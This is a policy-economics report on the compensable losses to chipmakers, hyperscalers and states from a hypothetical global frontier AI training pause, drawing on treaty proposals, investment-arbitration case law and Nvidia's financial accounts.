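# Estimating the compensable economic losses from a global pause on frontier AI training

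## What a training pause would stop and what counts as a loss

A frontier training pause is an international agreement to stop training AI models above an agreed level of computing or capability for a set time. Its supporters want time for research into making advanced AI safe. During the pause, the companies that supply the computing would lose business, and the states where they operate might ask for compensation as a condition of signing.

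No global agreement to pause frontier AI training exists, though researchers have published several proposals since 2023. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a full treaty text with commentary, but concede that the political will to adopt it is missing. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has called the higher forms of global agreement "unlikely". Any estimate of compensation is therefore based on a hypothetical treaty and depends heavily on its terms.

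### From the training run to the toolmaker

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google starts with a neural network whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are random. In pre-training, thousands of chips adjust those numbers until the network has learned the patterns in a very large body of data. Post-training adjusts them further, for example to make the model better at following instructions. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

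Developers use research compute for the final training run, for many experiments, and for generating training data with existing models. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Most AI accelerators, the chips built for AI computing, can be used for both research and inference, so a ban on training does not by itself make a data center useless.

AI developers get their money from users, who pay subscriptions or fees per request, and from investors, who fund them ahead of revenue. They spend most of it on computing, according to an analysis by Emberson and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Much of that spending goes to hyperscalers, the owners of very large data centers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet and Meta also develop models, so each is both the buyer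 and the seller of the computing it uses for them.

The data-center owner buys accelerators, mostly of Nvidia's design. Nvidia pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the processors. It also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main HBM suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The chip factories buy lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

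Only a few companies carry out each of these steps. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and that two or three companies make most of the HBM. Belfield compared the chain with the nuclear trade to show that regulators could monitor it. Each nuclear item under international export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chain have one to three. This concentration also matters for compensation, because the large claims would come from perhaps a dozen companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, plus a smaller group in China, which has its own chip industry.

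Taiwan might not be able to sign a pause treaty, because many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A compensation fund open only to signatories would then exclude Taiwan, which has the most important chip factories.

Each company's revenue in this chain is partly another company's cost. If a hyperscaler spends less on accelerators, Nvidia, TSMC and a memory maker can all lose sales from the same dollar, so adding up every company's lost sales overstates the total loss.

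### Three designs of pause

How much of this trade a pause would interrupt depends on what it bans. Three designs cover most of the range.

A run cap bans only the final training runs of models above the threshold. Developers can keep experimenting and training smaller models, and hyperscalers can keep building data centers. A research halt also stops the leading AI developers' experiments and other development computing, leaving them needing computing for little besides serving customers. A hardware halt also stops the sale of new accelerators and the building of new AI data centers. It would hurt chip designers, memory makers and toolmakers directly, while the other two designs would hurt them only by weakening demand from their customers. Under all three designs, existing models keep running in existing data centers.

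A run cap could still have a large indirect effect. Hyperscalers order hardware years ahead, partly because they expect bigger training runs. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a run ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. A treaty that ruled out such a run would remove one reason for those orders, even if every chip sale remained legal. The exposed share, meaning the fraction of AI computing, or of the spending on it, that a given pause would stop, depends on how much of the lost demand other uses would replace.

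Real proposals do not match the three designs exactly. Besides the text by Scher and colleagues, three others are specific enough to compare. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty that borrows from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls for halting large training runs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how such an agreement should end, which required assuming a design.

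| Proposal | Limit on training | Use of existing models | AI research | New accelerators | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban above the limit | No separate ban on research | No production limit | Run cap, extended to inference |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Threshold left open | Not the main target | No general ban | Production quotas, licenses, export controls | Run cap with a partial hardware halt |
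| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of existing models | Legal, under monitoring | Ban or control on work toward superintelligence | Legal, under monitoring; annual limits possible | Research halt |
| Finke | Ceiling on training compute, no figure | Probably unrestricted | No ban | No limit | Run cap |

The compute threshold matters as much as the type of ban. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a twentieth of what GPT-4 needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models already exceeded it in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit as a buffer against better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with less computing each year. A cap at that level would stop a good deal of ordinary commercial training as well as each developer's largest run.

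How a pause treats existing models probably matters most. Miotti's summary describes a promise not to develop systems above the limit, but the operative article also prohibits their "deployment, transfer, possession and use", with no exception for models trained before the treaty. Read literally, it would require developers to switch off GPT-4 and everything larger. Customer revenue would disappear along with training spending, and the claims would be far bigger than under a pause that still allowed inference. Newer proposals have moved away from this. Scher and colleagues want chips to stay in use so that people keep benefiting from current AI services, and Finke expects systems at least as powerful as today's to remain available.

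Even so, the text by Scher and colleagues could interrupt permitted business. Owners must power off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot confirm, and factories must stop making AI chips until they have acceptable monitoring. On-chip mechanisms for secure remote monitoring might take two to five years to develop, so monitoring would initially depend on on-site inspectors. If too few inspectors were ready when the treaty took effect, a research halt could at first be close to a hardware halt.

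The same text restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Nvidia could keep selling its current chips but could not release better ones, so customers who replace working chips mainly to get faster ones would have less reason to buy. None of the three designs includes this loss, which could be large for companies that depend on frequent new products.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose quotas on chip production, modeled on the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs and the output targets of the oil exporters' group OPEC. The loss depends on the size of the quota, which they leave to governments. Chipmakers would lose only their growth if the quota equaled last year's output, while a quota near zero would be a hardware halt.

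None of the four proposals makes a full hardware halt its main rule. Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring fails, and they count the lost value of the chips' permitted uses as a drawback. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyzes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Computing power keeps growing in that scenario while both countries comply. It seems reasonable to treat the losses from a hardware halt as an upper bound, and some version of a run cap or research halt as the more likely case.

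The proposals also differ in length. Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension. Scher and colleagues set no end date and think a halt might have to last decades. It is possible to estimate losses over five years, but nobody can confidently say what Nvidia would have sold in the twentieth year without the pause.

None of the four proposals has a clause compensating companies or states for lost sales, and none estimates what such compensation would cost. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets" but give no figure. They come closest to a payment scheme in an appendix on gathering chips into monitored sites. They suggest that governments could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips voluntarily, or buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. They also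 note that the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. These remarks concern hardware that somebody already owns, not the sales a memory maker would lose if its orders stopped.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a mix of subsidies and penalties for chipmakers, similar to what the US government used to get farmers to grow less under the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933. The Act is a precedent for paying producers to cut output, though they do not develop the idea. Miotti has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI among states, which is different from compensating for losses. Finke lists forgone short-term economic benefits as a cost of an agreement but does not estimate their value.

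### Four kinds of loss

Public argument about the cost of a pause tends to run together four quantities that can differ from one another many times over.

Forgone sales are the revenue a company would have had without the pause (the counterfactual) minus the revenue it actually has. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so claimants have to estimate it from order books, forecasts or past growth, and they have an interest in choosing the most optimistic of these.

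Lost profit is smaller than forgone sales because a company avoids some costs when it makes less. If Nvidia sells one fewer accelerator, it buys one fewer processor from TSMC and less memory. The avoidable-cost share is the fraction of each dollar of forgone sales that the seller saves in this way. It tends to be high for a company that buys its components and low for a factory whose main expense is machinery it has already paid for. It also rises with time, since a company can end leases and reduce its staff over five years but not over five weeks.

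A stranded asset is something already paid for that loses value because a pause stops its intended use, such as a half-finished data center designed for training and located far from customers. The loss is the fall in value, which may be much less than the original price if the owner can put the asset to another use. It also depends on how long the asset would have lasted. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, while manufacturing equipment can produce chips for many. A five-year pause would therefore outlast many of the AI chips installed when it began, which their owners would have had to replace anyway, but a chip factory would still have years of useful life left.

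Society would also forgo wider benefits during a pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists breakthroughs in science, medicine and economic productivity among the possible gains from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant tasks. Finke assumes that the governments signing an agreement would expect unrestricted AI development to bring a substantial and lasting rise in economic growth. Gains of that kind would be far larger than any company's losses. But no company or state owns a medical discovery that has not been made, and a full account for society would also have to credit the pause with the disasters it might prevent, which is its purpose. A company, or a state acting for its companies, can base a claim only on forgone sales, lost profit and stranded assets. Whether courts and governments would accept such a claim is a separate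 legal question.

### The basic formula

These quantities combine into a simple calculation for one company over one period:

claim = (counterfactual sales − actual sales) × (1 − avoidable-cost share) + stranded value − gains made elsewhere

Multiplying the first two factors gives lost profit. Stranded value should include only losses that lost profit does not already cover. A data center is worth what it can earn, so an owner who claimed both its lost earnings for the next five years and the whole fall in its market value would be claiming much of the same money twice. Gains made elsewhere are extra profits that the pause makes possible, such as profits from selling other customers the chips that a developer no longer wants for training. They also include a developer's own savings on training, which could be large. *Agreements Have a Clock* counts lower development costs among the benefits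 of a pause to both countries.

Suppose a chip designer would sell $100 million of accelerators in a year without a pause and $70 million with one. It avoids 40 cents of costs for each dollar of forgone sales, so its lost profit is $30 million × 0.6, or $18 million. Its specialized test equipment loses $5 million in value, and it earns $3 million in extra profit by moving engineers to other products. Its claim is 18 + 5 − 3 = $20 million, two-thirds of its forgone sales.

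The claim depends heavily on what the company would have sold without the pause. If the company persuades a tribunal that this figure is $120 million, 20 percent above the original forecast, its forgone sales rise from $30 million to $50 million and its claim rises 60 percent, from $20 million to $32 million. The avoidable-cost share matters nearly as much. If it is 70 percent instead of 40 percent, the original claim falls to $11 million.

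Some customers would postpone their orders until the pause ended, and Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a larger effort. If $10 million of the missing $30 million in orders arrived later at the same margin, the company would recover $6 million of profit, and its claim would fall from $20 million to $14 million, plus some compensation for the delay. Anyone settling the claim on the day the pause began would have to guess how much profit the company would later recover.

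## Which lost earnings courts and states have agreed to pay for

Companies mostly bear the losses that new laws cause them, because losing money to a government decision does not by itself entitle them to compensation. Governments compensate them if a court finds that the government broke a legal duty, or if a government decides to pay for their cooperation. Companies could seek compensation for a frontier training pause on either basis, and the amounts would probably differ greatly between the two.

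### The duty to make good a wrong

In 1922 Poland took over a nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, from its German owners. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled in the case that compensation should go as far as it can to "wipe-out all the consequences of the illegal act" (reproduced in the legal database Trans-Lex). The payment should put the victim in the position it would probably have been in without the act, so the court has to estimate what that position would have been.

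The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies international law, wrote this principle into Article 36 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state that commits a wrongful act must pay for any damage that can be measured in money, including "loss of profits insofar as it is established" (quoted in Paparinskis, 2024, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*). Under the official United Nations commentary, a state can claim for its companies' losses as well as its own.

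The rule covers only wrongful acts. The Chorzów judges objected to any reading under which a state would pay the same for lawful and unlawful takings. A government that signs a pause treaty has consented to the pause, so the other signatories do not wrong it by carrying out the treaty, and Article 36 gives it no claim against them. The standard could still matter if a government broke promises to a foreign investor while enforcing the pause. Negotiators would also cite it as a benchmark, though they would be free to depart from it. The general rules, which Shao's *Reconceptualizing Property by Pricing* describes as thin and abstract, give way wherever states agree on special ones.

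A claimant that proves a wrong must still prove its lost profits. Arbitrators usually require it to show with reasonable certainty that it would have made a profit, but then only to give a reasonable basis for estimating how much. Nvidia could easily meet the first requirement with its years of accounts and existing orders. An AI developer that has never made a profit would find it harder. In *Vivendi v. Argentina* (2007), the tribunal refused to award lost profits to a water company that had never made a profit while it ran its concession.

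States claiming lost public revenue have had less success. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines claimed lost registration fees after Guinea unlawfully seized a ship registered there, but the tribunal rejected the claim for lack of evidence. Paparinskis notes that in 2022 the International Court of Justice left open whether damage to a whole economy is compensable. A state seeking the tax revenue or growth it expected from AI would therefore have a much weaker legal case than a chipmaker with canceled orders.

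### Money spent and money expected

Valuers have two main ways to put a figure on a stopped project. The sunk-cost method counts what the owner has already spent. The discounted cash flow (DCF) method adds up the income the project would have produced and marks down each year's amount for delay and risk:

value = C₁ ÷ (1 + r) + C₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + C₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

C₁ is the net cash expected in the first year, C₂ in the second, and so on, and r is the discount rate, which rises with the risk. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a finished plant that would bring in $40 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. The company's sunk cost is $100 million, and the plant's DCF value is $246 million at a discount rate of 10 percent or $168 million at 20 percent.

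Those figures assume that the state closes the plant for good. If a five-year pause only postponed the ten years of income, its present value at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from $246 million to $153 million. The loss would be $93 million, less than the cost of building the plant. If the plant kept aging during the pause, the owner would lose the first five years of income, worth $152 million. AI accelerators age quickly, so the second calculation probably fits them better.

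Arbitrators choose between the methods case by case, and they have used DCF most readily for mines. In *Rusoro v. Venezuela* (2016), the tribunal listed the conditions under which DCF works well: a record of financial performance, reliable projections from before the dispute, a predictable selling price, secure financing, a discount rate that reflects political risk, and light or at least predictable regulation. The established chip companies have the financial record and probably the secure financing. But accelerators, unlike copper, have no quoted world price, and US rules on exporting them have changed repeatedly.

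When a project's future earnings are too uncertain, tribunals base awards on other evidence. The arbitrators in *Khan Resources v. Mongolia* (2015) rejected DCF for a uranium project because they could not tell whether the mine would have reached production, and relied instead on offers that buyers had made for it. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), which concerned a silver project that lacked permits and faced strong local opposition, the tribunal awarded the company only what it had already spent, about 3 percent of its claim. A data center that had only been announced, and had no permits or power connection, would be in a similar position.

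### Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan

Tethyan Copper, a joint venture of the mining companies Antofagasta and Barrick Gold, explored a large copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. In 2011 the province refused it a mining lease. Tethyan took a claim under the investment treaty between Australia and Pakistan to arbitrators at the World Bank Group's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). According to IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019), Pakistan lost because officials, including its president and prime minister, had assured Tethyan that it could mine, and because the tribunal held that the refusal amounted to an expropriation without compensation.

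In ICSID's *Award* (2019), the arbitrators set compensation at $4.087 billion. Tethyan's lawyers, Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), report a total of $5.9 billion, including $1.753 billion of interest up to the date of the award and $62 million of costs. The interest works out at about 4.8 percent a year, compounded from November 2011, which is consistent with the tribunal's chosen rate of US prime plus one percentage point.

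Sources differ on how much Tethyan had spent. IISD gives an original investment of $150 million. The company claimed more than $220 million, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019), and the arbitrators wrote of over $240 million spent on exploration. The principal sum was about 17 times the arbitrators' figure and 27 times IISD's. The $5.9 billion total was 39 times IISD's figure, but part of that total is interest and legal costs.

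The parties and the tribunal put very different values on the same deposit:

| Estimate | Method | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's expert, at most | 2006 purchase price, adjusted, plus planned spending | $149 million |
| Money spent on exploration | Sunk cost | Over $240 million |
| Tethyan's study of June 2010 | DCF at 10 percent | $1.2 billion for the whole project |
| The same study updated to November 2011 | DCF with newer prices and costs | $4.0 billion for the whole project, $3.0 billion for Tethyan's 75 percent |
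| Tribunal | "Modern" DCF after deductions | $4.087 billion |
| Tethyan's expert | "Modern" DCF before deductions | Over $8 billion |

The "modern" method prices each risk separately and counts the owner's ability to change its plans as conditions change. The tribunal preferred it because Tethyan had drilled extensively and completed detailed studies, nearly doubling the known resource since 2006. Pakistan's expert gave this work no value beyond its planned cost. He had also relied on an outside analyst's spreadsheet, which he mistook for Antofagasta's own. The tribunal deducted for political violence, the chance that Pakistan would not renew the lease after 30 years, and market risks over a 56-year mine life. Allens' *Australian investor wins big at ICSID* (2019) reports that Tethyan had asked for $11.43 billion.

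The valuation date also mattered. When the 2010 study was updated less than a year and a half later, the project's value more than tripled, partly because metal prices had risen. An AI company would benefit in the same way if a tribunal valued its losses as of the height of an investment boom.

Tethyan shows how large a claim for future earnings can be, but it is a poor guide to what a pause would cost. A copper mine can sell its output at a quoted price for decades, while an AI accelerator may be out of date in a few years. More importantly, the arbitrators were convinced that Balochistan refused the lease because it wanted to run its own mine. The closest parallel would be a government that stopped private companies from training frontier models and then trained its own.

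Some lawyers also doubt that tribunals should value losses by discounted cash flow (DCF). In the Commission's July 2026 debate on compensation, Oyarzábal (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, 2026) argued that DCF is used mainly in investment arbitration and is not settled law. In his view, fair market value measures the asset rather than the injury, and a tribunal that adds lost profits or interest to it can count the same money twice. He also backed a safeguard against crippling awards, because fear of them may discourage governments from regulating in the public interest.

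Tethyan's owners did not collect the full award. Under a settlement completed in 2022, Barrick returned to the project with a half share and Antofagasta left with about $900 million.

### Why most regulation goes uncompensated

A pause applied equally to every company, for the sake of public safety, would fall under a different line of cases.

Methanex, a Canadian company, made methanol, an ingredient of the gasoline additive MTBE. California banned MTBE because it was contaminating drinking water, and Methanex claimed about $970 million from the United States under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 2005 the tribunal dismissed the whole claim and ordered Methanex to pay roughly $4 million in costs. It held that a non-discriminatory regulation for a public purpose, adopted with due process, is not a compensable expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor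 not to regulate. Methanex had entered the industry knowing that regulators often restricted chemicals.

The tribunal also found no legally significant connection between the ban and Methanex, which sold an ingredient of the banned product rather than the product itself. This finding is directly relevant to memory makers and toolmakers, because a cap on training runs or a halt to research would affect them only through their customers.

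*Chemtura v. Canada* (2010) concerned lindane, a seed insecticide whose registration Canada ended after reviewing the health risks. The manufacturer sought nearly $80 million. The tribunal found that lindane made up too small a part of the company's sales for the ban to count as an expropriation, and that the ban was in any case a valid use of the state's power to protect health. It declined to reassess the science. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged health warnings covering 80 percent of the pack and a rule allowing only one version of each brand. It sought about $22 million, lost, and had to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's costs. Uruguay's membership of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention helped show that the rules served public health. A pause treaty could similarly help governments show that the restrictions they imposed under it served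 a public purpose.

Nearly every law lowers somebody's profits, and a government that had to pay for each one could hardly regulate. Companies can also anticipate regulation and allow for it in their prices and investments. And it would be odd to compensate a business for having to stop endangering other people. These arguments against compensation apply to AI with some force, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that AI could pose a risk of extinction. Their companies would struggle to argue that a safety restriction was unexpected.

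US constitutional law reaches similar results. In *Penn Central* (1978) New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, its reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action, and held that the city owed nothing. Three other Supreme Court decisions are closer to a pause:

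- In 1923 the Court refused compensation to Omnia, a company that lost a profitable contract when the government requisitioned its supplier's entire steel output.
- In 1958 it refused compensation to gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War so that miners would move to more useful metals.
- In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require payment, though it suggested that courts should be skeptical of bans lasting more than a year.

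A five-year pause would be almost twice as long as the Tahoe ban, so the last decision gives a government only partial comfort.

The doctrine also doesn't cover outright seizure. A state that takes property must pay for it, however good its reasons. Costa Rica expropriated a coastal estate for a nature reserve, and the arbitrators in *Santa Elena* (2000) held that the environmental purpose made no difference. Oyarzábal cites the case to show the effect of interest. The land was worth $4.15 million when the state took it, and the award 22 years later was about $16 million. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to pay farmers whose raisins it took to support prices. Seizing accelerators would therefore cost a government much more in compensation than forbidding one use of them. Specific promises also strengthen a claim, as they did for Tethyan, so a government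 that had courted a chip factory with written assurances would be more exposed to claims than one that had promised nothing.

A government might instead plead necessity, arguing that it had no other way to protect an essential interest from the danger. That might excuse a breach of an investment treaty, but Article 27 of the Commission's articles leaves open whether the state must still pay for material losses. Oyarzábal notes that tribunals have disagreed about this.

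Many of the likely claimants could not use investment treaties, because these protect only investments inside the country that imposes the measure. When the United States closed its border to Canadian cattle over mad cow disease, Canadian ranchers claimed for their lost sales, and a tribunal dismissed the case in 2008 because their investments were all in Canada. A claim by ASML for lost exports from the Netherlands would face the same objection. South Korean companies with factories in the United States are covered by a treaty, but under it non-discriminatory rules for public welfare count as indirect expropriations only in rare circumstances. Recent practice also suggests that compensation is unlikely, since the US government has not compensated chipmakers for sales they lost to its export controls.

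A general pause would probably create few enforceable claims for forgone sales. The main exceptions would be claims over seized hardware, broken promises and rules that singled out foreign companies.

### Payments that states have asked for

Governments sometimes pay compensation that no court would order. Germany agreed to pay about €4.35 billion to lignite companies and €2.4 billion to nuclear operators over its phase-outs, partly to end litigation. Claimants have fared worse in disputes between states.

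Oil exporters have argued since the early 1990s that they deserve help if climate policy reduces the demand for oil. Negotiators call rich countries' policies to cut emissions "response measures". Under the UN climate convention of 1992, parties must consider the needs of countries that such measures harm, including economies highly dependent on fossil fuel income. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialized countries should also strive to minimize the damage. Saudi Arabia and other OPEC members repeatedly asked for financial compensation. They obtained a negotiating forum and, in 2018, a committee of experts, but no fund that pays for lost oil revenue.

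One difficulty was that OPEC members would lose money only in comparison with a future in which they earned even more. The International Energy Agency projected in 2009 that even under strict emission cuts they would earn about $23 trillion from oil exports between 2008 and 2030, around four times what they had earned in the previous 23 years. Chipmakers would have the same trouble winning sympathy if a cap on training runs slowed their sales growth but didn't stop it. Saudi Arabia still joined the convention, the protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement, though none of them required it to produce less oil.

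Ecuador made a more concrete offer in 2007. President Rafael Correa proposed to leave about 850 million barrels of oil in the ground permanently if other countries paid $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half the income Ecuador expected to forgo. The oil lay in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields in Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon with exceptionally rich wildlife. The United Nations Development Programme ran the trust fund, and Ecuador promised refunds if a later government drilled.

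By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4 percent of the target. Correa abandoned the plan, and drilling began in 2016. Contributors had reason to doubt an indefinite promise from a government openly preparing to drill if the money did not come. Germany's development minister also worried that other oil states would ask for similar payments. Every potential donor would benefit from an intact forest whether or not it contributed, so each could wait for the others. In a 2023 referendum, about 59 percent of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling without foreign payment, though the government has been slow to close the wells.

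### The price of a signature

Ecuador had a legal right to drill, but nobody owed it the $3.6 billion it asked for. The money would have been an inducement, a payment that makes cooperation worthwhile. A legal entitlement depends on a past wrong and the size of the injury, while an inducement depends on what the recipient would otherwise do. The UN Compensation Commission paid legal entitlements for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Payments from the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries give up ozone-destroying chemicals, are closer to inducements.

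A pause treaty would mostly involve inducements. The least that a state must receive to be willing to join is

minimum payment = its loss − the value it places on the pause

and never less than zero. A state that would lose $10 billion and thinks the added safety is worth $8 billion needs $2 billion. If it came to fear advanced AI more and valued the pause at $12 billion, it would sign for nothing. The total bill could therefore be far smaller than the total loss, and a frightening accident could lower it further without changing anybody's sales.

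This reasoning assumes that no pause happens unless the state joins. That may be roughly true of the United States or the Netherlands, whose companies the rest of the supply chain can hardly replace. Most other states could expect a pause to go ahead without them. Suppose the state in the example could stay out and still enjoy nine-tenths of the safety, worth $7.2 billion, while its companies earned an extra $3 billion by serving customers the signatories had turned away. Refusing would then be worth $10.2 billion to it, while joining would be worth −$2 billion before any payment ($8 billion in safety minus $10 billion in losses). It would need $12.2 billion to sign, more than its entire loss, even though it values the pause as much as before. Trade restrictions on states outside the treaty would reduce that sum by making refusal less profitable.

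States also have good reason to misstate both their losses and the value they place on safety. The state that needs $2 billion could report a loss of $15 billion, say the added safety is worth only $2 billion to it, and ask for $13 billion. Other governments could check the reported loss only roughly, and could hardly check the value placed on safety at all. In Tethyan, opposing experts still differed by a factor of more than 50 over a single mine after years of litigation.

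Offering every state the same amount removes the reward for exaggerating losses, but it overpays some states. If three states need $2 billion, $5 billion and $9 billion to join, offering each $5 billion brings in the first two for $10 billion, $3 billion more than they need. Bringing in all three with equal payments costs $27 billion, against the $16 billion they need.

A government might refuse to sign a pause agreement without compensation for the companies that lost the most, even if the country as a whole came out ahead. The benefits of a pause would be spread over the whole population, while the losses would fall on a few large companies with good access to ministers. For the United States, where many of the losses would fall, much of the compensation might pass from American taxpayers to American shareholders.

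Companies that expected payment for canceled projects would have reason to inflate their losses by announcing more data centers and signing more chip orders before the treaty took effect. Negotiators could limit this by measuring losses against accounts and contracts from before the talks began. Paying in yearly installments, each conditional on inspection, would protect the payers against a government that took the money and later changed its mind, a risk that Ecuador's donors could not rule out.

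## Forgone sales of AI accelerators in company accounts

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI accelerators, so the size of a claim for forgone accelerator sales would depend largely on its accounts. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its data center business, which sells accelerators, the networking equipment that connects them, and complete systems, brought in $107.6 billion of that. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8 percent. Its operating income, which is what remains after research, sales and administrative costs are also subtracted, was $77.5 billion.

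Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, next quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, and the extra week accounts for roughly $9 billion.

The other sellers are much smaller than Nvidia, whose data center revenue was $194 billion over roughly the same period as the figures below. Broadcom, which designs custom accelerators with customers including Google, reported about $20 billion of AI revenue for its fiscal year to November 2025. AMD's data center business sold about $16.6 billion of products in 2025, including ordinary server processors. All three companies' sales have probably grown considerably since then, but Nvidia would still have by far the largest claim.

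Sales of Google's TPUs are harder to estimate. Google uses many of them itself, and Alphabet's 2025 accounts include the income from renting out the rest in its cloud revenue. Huawei, the leading Chinese seller, is not listed on a stock exchange and has not usually reported its accelerator sales separately. If China asked for compensation on Huawei's behalf, other governments would have to rely almost entirely on Huawei's own figures.

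Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately either (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*), so its accounts cannot show what share of its sales a run cap or a research halt would stop. Most of the calculations below therefore assume the upper bound, a hardware halt that stops all of those sales.

### From sales to lost profit

Suppose Nvidia loses $100 of sales at the October quarter's margins. It would have spent about $25 on making the products and about $8 on operating expenses. If it saves the $25 but keeps paying its staff, it loses $75, which is the gross margin. If it also cuts its operating expenses in proportion, it loses $67, which is the operating margin. The right margin for a claim lies between the two.

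The size of the loss depends mostly on how many engineers Nvidia would keep. In the quarterly report it filed in August, Nvidia (2026) put research and development at 84 percent of its operating expenses. If the company expected to sell new chips after a one-year pause, it would keep nearly all of its engineers, so its loss would be close to $75. During a five-year pause, it would probably let many of them go, especially under a treaty like the one by Scher and colleagues, which restricts research into better AI chips.

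A margin of 71 percent, halfway between the two, seems reasonable for a pause of a year or two. Nvidia's Compute & Networking segment, which includes nearly all of its data center business, had the same margin in the quarter to 26 July, earning $62.7 billion of operating income on $88.3 billion of revenue. The segment's operating income excludes share-based pay and some central costs, so the full operating margin would be a little lower.

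Net income would be a poor basis for a claim because it includes gains on Nvidia's investments in other companies. Those gains came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July, a fifth of net income before tax is taken into account. A claims body would also have to decide how to treat tax. Nvidia paid an effective rate of 16.5 percent over those months, so a tax-free payment equal to its lost pre-tax profit would leave its shareholders better off than the sales would have. If the US government also claimed the lost tax, that part of the loss would be claimed twice.

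TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, which was about $122 billion. That makes its accelerator revenue somewhat over $20 billion. TSMC cannot save the cost of machines it has already bought, so its lost profit on each dollar of lost sales could be higher than its gross margin. Most of its accelerator revenue is also a cost to chip designers such as Nvidia, and so are the memory makers' sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips.

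### Last year's sales or next year's forecast

Nvidia's revenue over the four quarters to October 2026 was $361.8 billion. A claims body could use that figure as an estimate of what Nvidia would have sold in a year without a pause. Nvidia's own forecast is about twice as large, so the company would probably prefer that.

In November the company raised its forecast of revenue growth in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, from about 70 percent to about 75 percent. Its revenue for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 and its guidance for the fourth add up to $424 billion, so 75 percent growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to $741 billion. The five-point increase in the forecast accounts for about $21 billion of that.

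The table shows what a one-year hardware halt would cost Nvidia under four baselines, assuming that the halt stops all data center sales and that lost profit equals 71 percent of lost sales. The last row also assumes that data center sales remain 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

| Baseline | Total revenue | Data center revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last audited year, to January 2026 | $216 billion | $194 billion | $138 billion |
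| Last four quarters, to October 2026 | $362 billion | $334 billion | $237 billion |
| October quarter multiplied by four | $463 billion | $430 billion | $306 billion |
| Company forecast for fiscal 2028 | $741 billion | $690 billion | $490 billion |

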